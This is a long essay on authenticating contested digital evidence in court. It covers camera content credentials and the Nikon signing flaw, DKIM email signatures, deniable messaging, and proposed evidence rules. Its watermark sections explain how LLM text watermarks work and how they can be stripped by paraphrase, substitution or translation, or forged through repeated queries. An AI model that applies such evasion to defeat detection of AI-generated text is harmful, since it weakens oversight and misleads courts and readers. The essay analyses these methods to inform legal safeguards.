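PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) describes how Horshack got one Nikon Z6 III to sign a picture he had taken with another. The camera's multiple exposure mode blends two shots and accepts a picture already on the memory card as the first. Horshack turned on signing in only one of his two cameras. With the other, he photographed a graphic that read "Hacked by Horshack!" He moved the memory card to the signing camera, chose that picture as the first exposure, and took the second with the lens cap on. The second frame was black, so the blended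 image showed only the graphic. The camera signed the image, and a public verification website accepted it.

He later got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airplane. In both experiments, the signatures were valid and he had not broken the cryptography, but the camera had signed an image that its sensor never captured.

Nikon suspended the service and emailed users that it would revoke every certificate it had issued. That was the right response, although honest photographers also lost the proof attached to their pictures. It did not fully work, because validators did not check for revoked certificates by default. The pictures failed validation when Horshack forced the check, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025).

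PetaPixel reported the revocation in September, but *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) dates it to November. The paper reports that more than six months later, an Adobe tool still rated Horshack's AI image as valid, while another validator rated it invalid. Neither mentioned the revocation. Two parties disputing such an image could each bring a supporting printout from an approved tool. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026) reports that the service was still disabled in August 2026.

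Golaszewski and colleagues also found problems in the standard itself. They replaced the time stamp on a signed image, and the validators displayed the new date without a warning. They changed the location on a photograph from a Pixel 10 Pro, which stores the location in a part of the file that the signature doesn't protect. An image that the Arizona Secretary of State's office signed in a trial of the system passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, though the file had not changed. The first two flaws matter most for the neighbor's photograph, because the prosecutor needs it to show that the man was at Marsh's car that night.

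The researchers conclude that nobody should yet rely on the system for legal evidence. One of them, Neal Krawetz, has developed a rival way of signing media, but anyone with the files can repeat these tests. The team's advice is sound if it means that a validator's approval should not settle a dispute. But Rule 901 doesn't require perfect evidence, and a signed original is much better than an unsigned copy if an examiner has checked its certificate for revocation. Some of the weaknesses are also shrinking. The Pixel 10 Pro and the January 2026 version of the standard include some of the team's suggestions, although the April version added no more.

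### Why a missing record proves little

Most photographs reach court without a provenance record. Attaching one is optional, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads strip it. The neighbor may have taken a properly signed photograph and then sent it to Marsh through an app that removed the signature.

If 5 percent of genuine photographs reach court with a valid record and no fakes do, then every fake lacks a record, but so do 95 percent of genuine photographs. The likelihood ratio in favor of a fake is about 1.05, so a missing record is almost worthless as evidence of fakery. If 90 percent of genuine photographs arrived with their records, the ratio would be 10.

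That second world is still far away. C2PA reports more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications of the standard, but that figure doesn't show how many photographs are signed. The first consumer camera to sign its pictures, a Leica, went on sale in October 2023. In May 2026 Canon (2026) began to offer news organizations a signing system for two of its cameras, starting in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. In September Apple (2026) announced a mode in which the iPhone 18 Pro signs the data from its sensor and produces an unalterable reference image, which people can compare with edited versions. Users have to turn the mode on, and at launch they could not take pictures with it in China or the European Union.

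Platforms may soon strip fewer records. The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026) reports that TikTok has taken a seat on C2PA's steering committee. Under a California law that Young and colleagues summarize, large platforms will have to preserve such records from January 2027 where that is technically feasible. The law will also require makers of cameras, phones and recorders to offer signing as an option on devices produced for sale in the state from 2028.

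Even if signing becomes common, the ratio will depend on the device. If the neighbor took the picture with a ten-year-old phone that cannot sign photographs, a missing record is equally likely whether the picture is real or fake, so the ratio is 1. If he hands over what he calls the original file from a phone that signs every photograph, he should have to explain why the record is missing.

### Email that anyone can check years later

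Content Credentials do little to authenticate the threat Marsh received, because it was a chat message. Young and colleagues note that the standard covers text only in files that can hold the record, such as PDFs and Office documents.

For years, many mail servers have signed outgoing email using DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), a system designed to catch forged senders. The server hashes the body of the message, signs that hash together with header lines such as the sender and the subject, and adds the signature to the message's hidden headers. It signs with a private key that belongs to the domain, the part of the address after the @ sign. The domain's owner publishes the matching public key online, and the receiving server uses it to check the signature on arrival. Anyone who has the complete original message can check the signature again later, but a screenshot or printout is not enough.

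Journalists have used these signatures to test leaked email. The Washington Post had the cryptographer Matthew Green and the security consultant Jake Williams examine a copy of a portable drive that reportedly held data from a laptop belonging to Hunter Biden, son of President Joe Biden. They verified the signatures on nearly 22,000 emails, according to a passage from the Post's report quoted by emptywheel, a blog on law and national security. They could not authenticate one of the most discussed emails, which mentioned a "big guy."

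An authentic email can fail a signature check. The sender's server may never have signed it, or, as ProPublica's *Authenticating Email Using DKIM and ARC* explains, the domain's owner may have changed the public key since. ProPublica ran into the first problem in 2017 when it examined emails from Marc Kasowitz, then President Trump's personal lawyer, whose firm's server did not sign its mail. But the recipient used Gmail, and Google had signed the mail on arrival under a related system called ARC.

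DKIM ties an email to a domain, so its value as evidence depends on who controls that domain. If Marsh had received the threat from Cole's personal Gmail address, Google's signature would be strong evidence that his account sent those exact words, though his roommate could still have typed them. If the threat had come from an address at the catering business that Cole and Marsh ran together, the signature would prove less, because Marsh might still have an administrator's password that could let her send signed mail in Cole's name.

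Green thinks the signatures prove too much. In Cryptography Engineering's *Ok Google*, he asked Google to publish its old private keys so that anyone could forge a signature on old mail and thieves could no longer prove that stolen emails were real. This would protect people whose mail is stolen, but it would also take evidence away from someone who needs to prove that an old email is genuine. An examiner could reduce the loss by verifying the email and documenting the result before the key becomes public.

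### Messages built to be deniable

Some messaging apps already offer the deniability that Green wants for email. *SoK* (2018), a survey of email security, calls a message deniable if the recipient can tell who sent it but has no evidence that would convince anyone else.

The protocol behind Signal, which WhatsApp also uses, achieves this with shared keys. When Cole's phone and Marsh's phone start a conversation, they agree on secret keys that only they hold. Cole's phone uses one of them to compute a short code for each message, and Marsh's phone repeats the calculation. If the codes match, Marsh knows the message came from Cole's phone, since she didn't write it and no other phone has the key. A judge cannot draw that conclusion, because Marsh's phone could have computed the same code for a message she invented. If Cole's phone used a digital signature instead, Marsh's phone could check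 the signature but not produce it.

Cryptographic deniability seems to have had little effect in court. In *Real-World Deniability in Messaging* (2025), Daniel Collins, Simone Colombo and Loïs Huguenin-Dumittan looked at 140 Swiss court cases that used chat conversations as evidence and found none that considered it. Courts can rely on the copy stored on a phone or the word of a participant, neither of which depends on the cryptography.

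Cryptographic deniability might matter more in court if a lawyer explained it. In *Is Cryptographic Deniability Sufficient?*, Nathan Reitinger and colleagues (2023) gave 1,200 people a courtroom scenario in which someone denied writing a message. A bare denial had little effect. People who could try a tool for forging screenshots, or who merely learned that one existed, were much more likely to believe the denial. Testimony from a cryptographer that there was no proof of authorship also helped, though less. The survey did not include deliberation or a full trial, but it suggests that showing people an easy way to forge messages sways them more than explaining the mathematics correctly. That is a reason for judges to ask, as in *Peterson*, whether a demonstration has any connection to the case.

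Deniability protects a dissident when police seize a friend's phone, but it can hurt someone framed with an invented message. If Cole and Marsh had used an app that signed every message, Marsh could not have forged a validly signed threat from Cole on her own phone, and her failure to produce a valid signature would have helped him.

### Admitting a signed record

A party can offer these records under existing rules. An examiner can certify the result of a signature check under Rule 902(13) and a copy of the file under Rule 902(14). Because of the Nikon case, the certificate should name the validator and its version, and state whether the examiner checked for revocation. For an email, the examiner should also save the public key, because the domain's owner might replace it before trial.

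The hearsay rule usually doesn't bar what a device records automatically, because hearsay has to be a person's statement. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the Ninth Circuit held that a map marker and coordinates generated by Google Earth were not hearsay. The same reasoning should cover a time the neighbor's phone recorded automatically. But if the neighbor typed the caption "Ray Cole slashing tires," the caption is his own statement, and a signature doesn't make it admissible.

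### Cost, privacy and people with older phones

Signing often costs money. The iPhone 18 Pro starts at $1,199, and The Phoblographer reports that Sony requires photographers to buy a license for signing. News agencies can afford this, but many people seeking a protective order cannot.

Signed records can also expose people who need to stay anonymous. Masnick, who writes for the technology blog Techdirt, repeats a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A documentary filmmaker gives her name, email address and country when she installs editing software that supports C2PA. She later wants to anonymously send reporters footage of corporate wrongdoing, but the record in the file might identify her.

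Two of the weaknesses that Golaszewski and colleagues found come from the standard's designers' attempts to protect privacy. The signature can leave out a photograph's location so that a user can delete it later, but this also lets a forger change it. The designers also made checks for revoked certificates optional. The researchers argue that the standard could protect both privacy and security, for example by adding separate signatures for information that a user may want to remove and by letting validators download whole lists of revoked certificates.

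Signing could also cast suspicion on everyone who doesn't do it. People can easily strip a record that marks a file as AI-made, and *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that to deter this, a checker would have to treat any file without a record as suspect. Young and colleagues also worry that people will discredit authentic media for lacking one. A woman who photographs her injuries with a cheap phone could then face doubts that the owner of a new iPhone would not. A judge can avoid this by first asking whether her phone could have signed the photo and, if it could not, giving the missing signature no weight.

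## What does a watermark in a text prove?

A signed record must be attached to a file, but the threat to Nina Marsh reached her as plain text in a chat. A text watermark is a pattern in the choice of words, so it remains when someone copies them into a message or a court exhibit. To add one, the company that runs an AI model biases the model's word choices in a way readers can't see, and it later tests for the pattern with a secret key. In a long text, a match can be good evidence that the company's model wrote or reworked the words. The test can't identify who asked for them, and it provides almost no evidence about a text as short as a 15-word threat.

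### How a secret key leaves a pattern

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary and picks one at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely. Often several tokens would fit. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and," which could continue with "overcast" or "grey."

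In 2023, John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published a way to hide a pattern in such choices. Their green list method works like this:

1. Before the model picks a token, software combines the secret key with the preceding text and uses the result to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The division looks random and changes as the text changes.
2. The software adds a small bonus to the score of every green token, so the model picks green tokens more often than it otherwise would.
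3. To check a text, someone with the key rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens. She doesn't need the model.

Someone who has never seen the lists will use green tokens only about as often as chance predicts. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) measures any excess with a z-score:

z = (G − gT) / √(T g (1 − g))

G is the number of green tokens, T is the length of the text, and g is the share of green tokens expected by chance. The top of the fraction is the surplus of green tokens over the number expected by chance, and the bottom is the standard deviation, the usual size of a chance fluctuation.

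Suppose g is 0.5, the watermark raises the green share to 70 percent, and each word is one token. A watermarked 25-word text would average 17.5 green words, 5 more than unmarked text. The standard deviation is 2.5, so z is 2. Unmarked text scores that high about 1 time in 44, which is far too often for a court to rely on the score. A watermarked 200-word text would average 140 green words, 40 more than unmarked text. The standard deviation is 7.07, so z is about 5.7, which unmarked text would reach about 1 time in 130 million.

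A jury should not hear that last number, because the formula treats each word as a separate coin toss, while real writing repeats phrases. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also notes that z-scores produce more false positives in practice than the theory predicts, so a company has to measure its error rate on real text.

### Why short posts are a problem

If 70 percent of its words were green, the 15-word threat to Marsh would have a z-score of about 1.5, which unmarked text reaches about 1 time in 16. The actual evidence would be weaker, because most words in a sentence have no good substitute. *Claude’s Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026), by the media company Every, gives an example in which only eight words of a 55-word paragraph were likely places for a swap. Seven of the eight matched the key in the marked version, compared with four in the unmarked one. Seven or more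 matches in eight would occur by chance about 1 time in 28.

A detector that doesn't use the model also can't tell which eight words had substitutes. If it counts all 55 words, and half of the other 47 match by chance, z falls from 2.1 to 0.8. At the same rate of substitutes, the threat would have about two such words.

If Marsh had received forty messages, an examiner could test them together, but any that the sender typed himself would make the watermark harder to detect.

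### The marks in use today

Google has marked text from its Gemini chatbot since 2024. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the method, SynthID-Text, which replaces the green list bonus with a tournament. In a three-round version, the software draws eight candidates for the next token using the model's own probabilities, so a likely token may appear several times. The key and the last four tokens determine whether each candidate scores 0 or 1 in each round. Each round pairs the candidates and keeps the higher scorer from each pair, with ties broken at random. The last remaining candidate becomes the next token. The detector averages the scores over the whole text, and this average is about one half in unmarked writing and higher in marked writing.

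Google's watermark uses a tournament to choose words. In its usual setting, the tournament doesn't change how likely each word is on average. Google tested it on nearly 20 million live Gemini responses, and users' feedback showed no loss of quality.

Anthropic followed in August 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to start watermarking Claude-generated text, images* (2026) traces the news to an August 10 help article. Four days later, Anthropic explained that Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 marked models. Six older models may produce text without a reliable mark if a customer changes certain settings.

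Both companies must now mark text under Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which since August 2, 2026 has required providers to ensure that their systems' output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated," as far as this is technically feasible. Systems already on the market had until December 2, according to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) is a voluntary guide to compliance that about 190 organizations have signed. The code exempts texts under 200 tokens, roughly 150 English words, so it doesn't require a mark on most of the posts and messages disputed in court.

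The duty is European, but it affects American disputes because Anthropic marks Claude's text worldwide. The company says it does not yet have a durable way to limit the marks by region.

Many users objected to the watermark. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, sort their complaints, some of which contradict each other: the mark would spoil computer code, secretly identify users, be trivial to remove, and be impossible to escape. They tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two freely available models and found no measurable harm to prose. The watermark made one model's code about three percentage points less likely to work and didn't affect the other's.

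Detection worked less well. With a cutoff that wrongly flagged 1 percent of unmarked texts, the detector caught 39 percent of marked prose passages at 200 tokens and 56 to 59 percent at 400. On code it did little better than guessing. A flag on prose has a likelihood ratio of 39 at 200 tokens and 56 to 59 at 400. That is useful evidence, but much weaker than the 70 percent example suggests. Claude's detector could be better or worse, because Nemecek and colleagues used a simple scoring method and no company has disclosed how it sets its detector's cutoff.

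### What a positive result supports

Suppose Marsh had received a 600-word letter instead of a chat message, and Anthropic's detector found Claude's mark in it. Claude was probably involved, but Anthropic warns that the test can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. Claude's translations also carry the mark. Like any sign of AI use, the result matters only to the extent that an impostor would be more or less likely than Ray Cole to have used Claude.

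The watermark shows which company's model was involved, which may help distinguish between two suspects. Suppose Cole uses Claude for 40 percent of his letters, while his roommate pays for Gemini and would use Claude for 4 percent. A Claude watermark then gives a likelihood ratio of 10 in favor of Cole being the source. But a roommate who wanted to frame Cole might choose Claude because Cole uses it, and the watermark would then do little to distinguish between them.

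A watermark is most useful as evidence when it is newer than the text's claimed date. Claude's text carried no watermark before August 2026. If Marsh produces a letter with Claude's watermark and says Cole emailed it to her in 2025, either the letter is newer than she says or someone has since put it through Claude. She would have to explain which. Examiners have long exposed forged documents in the same way, by finding paper or typefaces newer than the date on the page.

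A watermark test works only if the examiner runs it on the words in the native record. If an interpreter used Claude to translate a Spanish message for the court, the English exhibit may carry a watermark even though a person typed every word of the original.

### Why a negative result proves little

Forgers can avoid a detectable watermark in several ways. They can run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on their own computer and leave the watermark off. They can use another company's chatbot, whose watermark Anthropic's key won't detect. They can also use a model from before watermarking began, or rewrite the watermarked text.

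The detector that Nemecek and colleagues tested misses the watermark in 61 percent of marked 200-token texts and correctly finds none in 99 percent of unmarked texts. Even if every forger used a marked model, a negative result would therefore be only 1.6 times as likely for a text a person wrote unaided as for a forgery. If only a third of forgers used a model whose watermark the examiner can test for, the ratio would drop to about 1.1.

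### Removing a mark

In a system that uses the previous four tokens, changing one word can spoil the check on that word and on the next four. If a forger replaces one word in ten at random in the 200-word example, about 59 percent of the checks survive and z falls from 5.7 to 3.3. Replacing one word in five leaves 33 percent of the checks and a z of 1.9. Anthropic's claim that light editing probably won't remove the mark completely is therefore reasonable for a long document, but the same editing could hide the mark in a short one.

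A forger can also use a second, unmarked model to rewrite the text. Nemecek and colleagues cite research showing that this greatly weakens the signal and that translation destroys it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that people who paraphrased marked text by hand left traces of the pattern, but a detector needed about 800 tokens on average to find them at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, argue that strong watermarking is impossible against someone who keeps adapting the attack. The result they rely on assumes an attacker who can generate rewrites and judge their quality, which a person with a good chatbot can do.

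Tools advertised as removing watermarks may not work. Within a week of Anthropic's announcement, a program advertised as removing Claude's watermark had more than 10,000 endorsements on the code-sharing site GitHub, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

### Forging a mark to incriminate someone

In 2024, Nikola Jovanović, Robin Staab and Martin Vechev of ETH Zurich showed that a watermark can be removed from a model's text or forged on text the model did not write. They sent many requests to a watermarked model to work out which words it favored in which contexts. Their attacks succeeded more than 80 percent of the time on average, at a cost of under $50. They attacked green list methods, so the success rate doesn't apply directly to Claude or Gemini.

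An impostor would rarely need to forge a watermark to frame Cole. He could ask Claude to draft the threat, and the text would carry Claude's real watermark. A forged watermark is more dangerous when AI use is itself the accusation. Someone could add one to a witness's genuine statement or a student's own essay to make it look machine-written.

A person with no technical skill can also delete the word "not" from one sentence of a long marked text, which reverses the sentence's meaning but leaves nearly all of the pattern in place. A detector would still find the mark, even though the model never wrote the altered sentence.

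Forgery would be a greater threat if marks identified users. Some watermarking methods can carry a short message, such as an account number. Anthropic says its mark holds no information about the user. Nemecek and colleagues point out that outsiders can't confirm this, because a company could give each customer a separate key and trace a text by checking which key detects its mark. If a court relied on such a system to name a person, a forger with a stolen key could choose whom to blame.

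### Testing a result when the company holds the key

*Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) examines from the outside whether Claude models carry a watermark. Desyatirikov asked them thousands of times to write a long number and then choose one of four fruits, to see whether the number's last digit swayed the choice as a keyed pattern would. The digit strongly swayed the choice in Claude Fable 5.1. In Claude Sonnet 5, it did not in September but did in November, after Anthropic had listed that model as marked.

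But Claude Haiku 4.5, also listed as marked by then, showed no such effect, and an unmarked open-weight model showed one as large as Fable's. The Fable test was inconclusive under the rules he had set in advance, because the model refused 44 percent of the requests and refused some numbers more often than others. He thinks a watermark is the most likely explanation, but that only the provider's detector can show whether a response carries one. If he couldn't tell from thousands of questions whether a whole model is marked, Cole's expert can't expect to tell whether one letter is marked without the company's help.

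Police may get access to watermark detectors more easily than defendants. Anthropic's detector is in private preview, and the company lists regulators, law enforcement, journalists and researchers among the eligible users, but not defendants or their lawyers. The European Commission's code lets companies restrict text detectors to verified experts with a legitimate need, but gives law enforcement free and unlimited use. As of October 30, 2026, Google's public checker didn't accept text, according to the digital agency Opace.

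A detective could therefore test the letter to Marsh, though Cole's expert could not. If the result favored Cole, *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) would require the prosecutor to disclose it, but the decision does not require the police to run the test. Cole's lawyer could ask the judge for a subpoena or an order that the prosecutor have the letter tested.

As with other detectors, a party offering a watermark result needs the error rates on similar texts. The party should also get the score, because a letter just over the cutoff and a letter far beyond it may both be reported as "detected," though the higher score is much stronger evidence. A court needs a measured false positive rate even if, as the United Nations University argues, false positives on human writing are less likely than people expect.

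Running more tests also raises the chance of a false positive. If police run one unmarked message through 20 companies' detectors, each with a 1 percent false positive rate, the chance of at least one false positive is 18 percent. This should become less of a problem after February 2, 2027, when signatories to the European code must make their detection systems work together, for example through a public signal that identifies the right detector.

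A judge can test the company's claims without the key. An independent expert could mix the disputed letter into a batch of marked and unmarked texts of similar length and send them to the company without saying which is which. The company's answers would show how often the detector is wrong. The batch has to be large, because 300 unmarked texts without a false hit would show only that the false positive rate is probably below 1 percent.

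Courts have already had to decide whether defendants can examine secret software that interprets DNA mixtures. In the 2015 *Chubbs* case, a California appeals court refused to make a company reveal its source code, but in *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered access under a protective order. Defendants should get that kind of access to a watermark detector's code and settings. A judge should try a blind test before ordering disclosure of the watermark's secret key, because a leaked key would let people forge the company's mark on any text.

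The company's paperwork won't replace this scrutiny. Under the European code, a user can download a signed result that includes a hash of the submitted text and the time of the test. That proves which text the detector examined, but not that the result was correct. In criminal trials, *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009) generally stops prosecutors from offering a forensic analyst's certificate without calling the analyst to testify. The same reasoning should apply if an employee of the AI company prepares a report for the prosecution. It is less clear whether it applies if a detective submits the letter himself and prints an automatic result.

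It is unclear whether any court has admitted a text watermark as evidence. Few parties have had the chance to offer one, since most people still can't use the detectors.

### Logs of who asked for the text

A chatbot company's records can provide information that a watermark can't. A matching request and draft in Cole's chat history would be far stronger evidence than any count of favored words, even for a 15-word message, though someone else may have been using the account.

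Dathathri and colleagues describe a form of logging in which a company stores everything its model writes and searches the collection for a match. They note that this raises privacy concerns, since the company would have to store and search everybody's conversations. The European code makes logging optional and limits it to the system's output, with limited storage periods and prompt deletion. It expressly imposes no general duty to keep users' requests. A log kept within those limits might show that a company's model wrote the threat but not who asked for it.

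Ordinary chat histories contain more information. In a civil case, a judge can order Cole to hand over his, and Marsh can subpoena the roommate for theirs. A private party would have a harder time getting them from the company, because courts have not settled whether the Stored Communications Act protects conversations with a chatbot. Police can get a warrant, and Forbes reported in October 2025 that federal investigators had used one to ask OpenAI for details of the person who had typed particular prompts.

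The history may be gone by then, because users can delete it and companies erase deleted chats after a while. In May 2025, a magistrate judge in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including the private conversations of people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. A request to preserve one named account would do far less harm, and Cole's lawyer should make it early.

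If nobody knows which account to ask about, police might want a company to search every user's conversations for the words of the threat. Police have made similar requests to search engines. In *People v. Seymour* (2023), Colorado detectives asked Google who had searched for the address of a house before a fatal arson, and the state's supreme court allowed the evidence because the detectives had acted in good faith. A search for 15 exact words, misspelling included, would probably point to fewer innocent people than a search for an address. But the company would still have to search millions of private conversations, and it would find nothing if the forger had used an open-weight model on his own laptop.

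## Who should have to prove that a disputed item is real or fake?

Often the logs, signatures or watermark scores that would settle a dispute were not kept or can't be obtained, and the result may then depend on which side has the burden of proof. New York's highest court split 4 to 3 over that question on February 17, 2026, in *Matter of M.S.*, the family court case about videos of apparent child abuse.

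### Four judges against three

Courts have long accepted matching a video to the real room as a way to authenticate it. Daniel Capra's April 2026 memo to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules quotes the majority's view that deepfakes have made matching "a more suspect form of authentication." The majority was also wary of the technically skilled person who had held the videos.

In dissent, Judge Singas objected to requiring an expert when nobody had offered evidence of fakery. She cited *People v. Gonzales* (2019), in which a Colorado appeals court held that the possibility of falsified recordings doesn't justify strict rules where nobody has a colorable claim of alteration. She also quoted Capra (2024), who wrote that a claim like "it might be a deepfake" "has to be a nonevent." Judge Troutman, also dissenting, asked how one side is supposed to show that a video is real if the other can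 raise the possibility of fakery without evidence and circumstantial evidence can't answer it.

The dissenters were a little unfair, because the majority did have in mind a particular person who had access to the videos and some skill. But his skill isn't evidence that he used it, and many people now have enough skill to make a fake video. The usual reason for strictness doesn't apply here either, because New York's Family Court has no juries, so a judge there can admit a doubtful video and then give it little weight.

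### Draft Rule 901(c)

Singas preferred the approach in draft Rule 901(c), which the committee has prepared but not approved. The April 2026 version has two steps:

1. A party who says that generative AI fabricated an item, in whole or in part, must present "evidence sufficient to support a finding of fabrication." If the party doesn't, the judge makes no inquiry and the reasonable juror test applies as usual.
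2. If the party does, the item is admissible only if the proponent persuades the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.

The higher threshold matters only when the judge doubts that an item is real but a reasonable juror could believe it is. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 40 percent chance that Ray Cole wrote the threat to Nina Marsh. Today the jury would see the message. Under the draft, the judge would exclude it if Cole had made the opening showing. If she thought the chance was 60 percent, she would admit it under either rule.

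The draft also applies to items that normally need no outside proof of authenticity under Rule 902, such as newspapers. It defines generative AI as a computer system that "emulates the structure and characteristics of input data" to create synthetic content, including text. The opponent must give reasonable notice before trial. Capra considered a fixed deadline of perhaps 30 days but rejected it because signs of a fake can turn up at any time and judges would routinely grant exceptions.

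The most important part of the accompanying Committee Note concerns friends who testify that they recognize a voice. Their testimony satisfies Rule 901 today, but under the draft it would not ordinarily be enough once the opponent had made its showing, because a good fake can fool a friend too. Capra thinks this would have helped the court in *Burnley v. Valentin*, where a witness had identified the defendant's voice. The Note cites *Peterson* and leaves the broader argument that nothing can be believed anymore to Rule 403 and judges' control over lawyers.

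Capra revised the draft in a memo dated September 15, which Brinsa describes. The rule would not apply when a party offers a deepfake in order to prove that it is one, as a prosecutor might in a fraud trial. An item that passed the judge would remain open to attack before the jury. Capra also proposed listing facts in the Note that could support the opponent's showing:

- missing or odd metadata
- inconsistent timestamps
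- unexplained edits or compression artifacts
- a copy offered without the native file
- gaps in custody that gave someone a chance to tamper
- glitches in the sound or its synchronization
- the proponent's known use of generative AI tools
- independent evidence that contradicts the item

Brinsa points out that at most two of the eight entries on the draft's list describe anything a person could see or hear in the item itself. That is the list's main strength, since people are poor at spotting fakes. It also brings the draft closer to the New York majority than Singas's dissent suggests. A skilled person's custody of the videos in *M.S.* looks much like the gap in custody on the list, although the draft would not require the proponent to answer it with an expert.

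### The rival proposals

Paul Grimm, a former federal judge, and Maura Grossman, a lawyer and computer science researcher, proposed their own Rule 901(c) in 2023. Under their rule, the party challenging an electronic item would have to show that it was more likely than not fabricated or altered. The party offering the item could then get it admitted only by showing that its value as proof outweighed its prejudicial effect. According to EDRM's *The Problem of Deepfakes and AI-Generated Evidence*, Capra did not like the idea.

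The test fits the problem badly. An item that the judge has found to be probably fake has little value as proof, so there is little left to weigh. The opponent's burden is also very heavy for someone without an expert, and Grimm and Grossman later lowered it. But their proposal has one advantage over the committee's, because it covers altered electronic evidence whatever tool the forger used.

Law professor Rebecca Delfino wants judges rather than juries to decide whether evidence is authentic. She told Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews* that studies are beginning to show jurors can't detect deepfakes, and that the committee dismissed her plan "out of hand." In her submission to the committee, Delfino (2025) cites cases such as a Michigan prosecution in which the defendant suggested that Facebook posts by other people that used his picture and gang name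 were fake.

Delfino's plan has two problems. First, in the study behind Legal Theory Blog's post on the "authentication illusion," legal training did not help people tell authentic items from AI-generated ones. Second, in a case like Cole's, writing the message is the crime itself. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Gaudin* (1995) that a jury must decide every element of a crime, so a judge's finding that the message was authentic could not bind the jury. Delfino did persuade the committee that the rule should cover only "generative" AI.

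| Approach | What the opponent must show | What the proponent must then show |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 901 today | Nothing | Enough for a reasonable juror to find the item authentic |
| *M.S.* majority, as the dissenters read it | A possibility of fakery | Strong proof, probably from an expert |
| Draft Rule 901(c) | Enough for a reasonable juror to find AI fabrication | That the item is more likely than not authentic |
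| Grimm and Grossman, 2023 | That the item is more likely than not fabricated or altered | That its value outweighs its prejudice |
| Delfino | Nothing specific | Enough to persuade the judge, who decides authenticity |

Ontario's Civil Rules Committee has consulted on draft rules, for civil cases only, that would require some evidence of AI fabrication before the burden moves to the party relying on the item. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) describes new guidance for Canadian judges generally, which is not binding and creates no new law. Under the guidance, judges should not accept a claim of fakery merely because the technology exists, or dismiss one without considering it. The guidance cites *R. v. Medow* (2025), in which an Ontario judge accepted that deepfakes are improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated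 police body camera footage.

A 2025 amendment to Louisiana's Code of Civil Procedure requires lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify evidence before they offer it. This puts the work on someone who can ask the client for the original file before any dispute begins. But the duty doesn't cover evidence offered by people without lawyers, such as the plaintiffs in *Mendones* or most people applying for a protective order.

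### Will jurors adjust by themselves?

Edward Cheng makes the best case against any new rule, in an essay excerpted in Capra's memo. People trust recordings because good forgeries used to be hard to make. If anyone can now make one, Cheng argues, jurors will assume fewer recordings are genuine, and a video will be only as credible as the witness who vouches for it. Jurors may make mistakes while they adjust, but they also overrate eyewitnesses and their own ability to spot liars. Courts handle those errors with cross-examination, experts and, occasionally, instructions to the jury.

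Capra replies that the meantime could be long, and that a lower general estimate of how likely videos are to be real applies equally to real and fake ones. The second point is stronger, because jurors who correctly believe that 1 recording in 5 is fake still don't know which one it is, so they doubt an honest victim's video as much as a forger's. A rule helps only if the judge can tell real videos from fake ones better than the jury can.

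Capra thinks judges can assess authenticity better than jurors, partly because they see these disputes repeatedly. The authentication study gives little support for that if judges merely look at the item. But a judge deciding a preliminary question can also consider material the jury may never hear, such as hearsay, and can order a party to produce a phone. Judges have a real advantage only when they use these powers instead of relying on their impression of a video.

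### Cost, delay and the number of cases

Any inquiry costs money, as the casino case *DeMissie* showed. The *M.S.* approach could put that expense on everyone who offers a video. Draft Rule 901(c) spares most proponents, but it makes the opponent pay first, who may be a defendant with a public defender and no access to the file.

Rulemaking is also slow. Capra calculated that if the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules had approved the draft for public comment in May 2026, it could have taken effect no earlier than December 1, 2028. He suggested publishing the draft in May 2026 and withdrawing it a year later if few deepfakes had appeared. The committee chose instead to perfect the text and hold it until courts need it, so that it would be "ready to go without delay." This saves only drafting time, because public comment and later approvals would still take more than two years. A federal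 rule would not bind the state courts that handle most threat cases and family disputes.

The committee waited mainly because few courts have had to deal with deepfakes. Capra used to agree that the rule would rarely be needed. By April he could list several cases, including *Bryan v. City of Philadelphia*, in which a man claimed that police had used body camera video altered by AI to convict him. The court resolved his claims on other grounds. Five commenters on proposed Rule 707 also asked for a deepfake rule, though Rule 707 covers a different subject.

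In a January 2026 survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, 15 of 931 judges said they had faced a deepfake challenge. The response rate was 45 percent. Ten of the 15 had faced one challenge, one had faced two, and four had faced three or four, for a total of roughly 24 to 28 over 2024 and 2025.

The researchers could trace only four of the cases, and none produced a ruling on whether a recording was a deepfake:

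- In one, the expert report came too late.
- Another concerned a zoomed-in clip, which isn't fakery.
- The third was the Texas informant's false evidence.
- The fourth docket showed no dispute at all.

The survey is good evidence that federal judges rarely see these challenges, but poor evidence of how often people use fakes. It left out text messages, state courts and fakes that nobody questioned. More than half of the judges did not reply, and nobody knows whether judges who had seen a challenge were more likely to answer.

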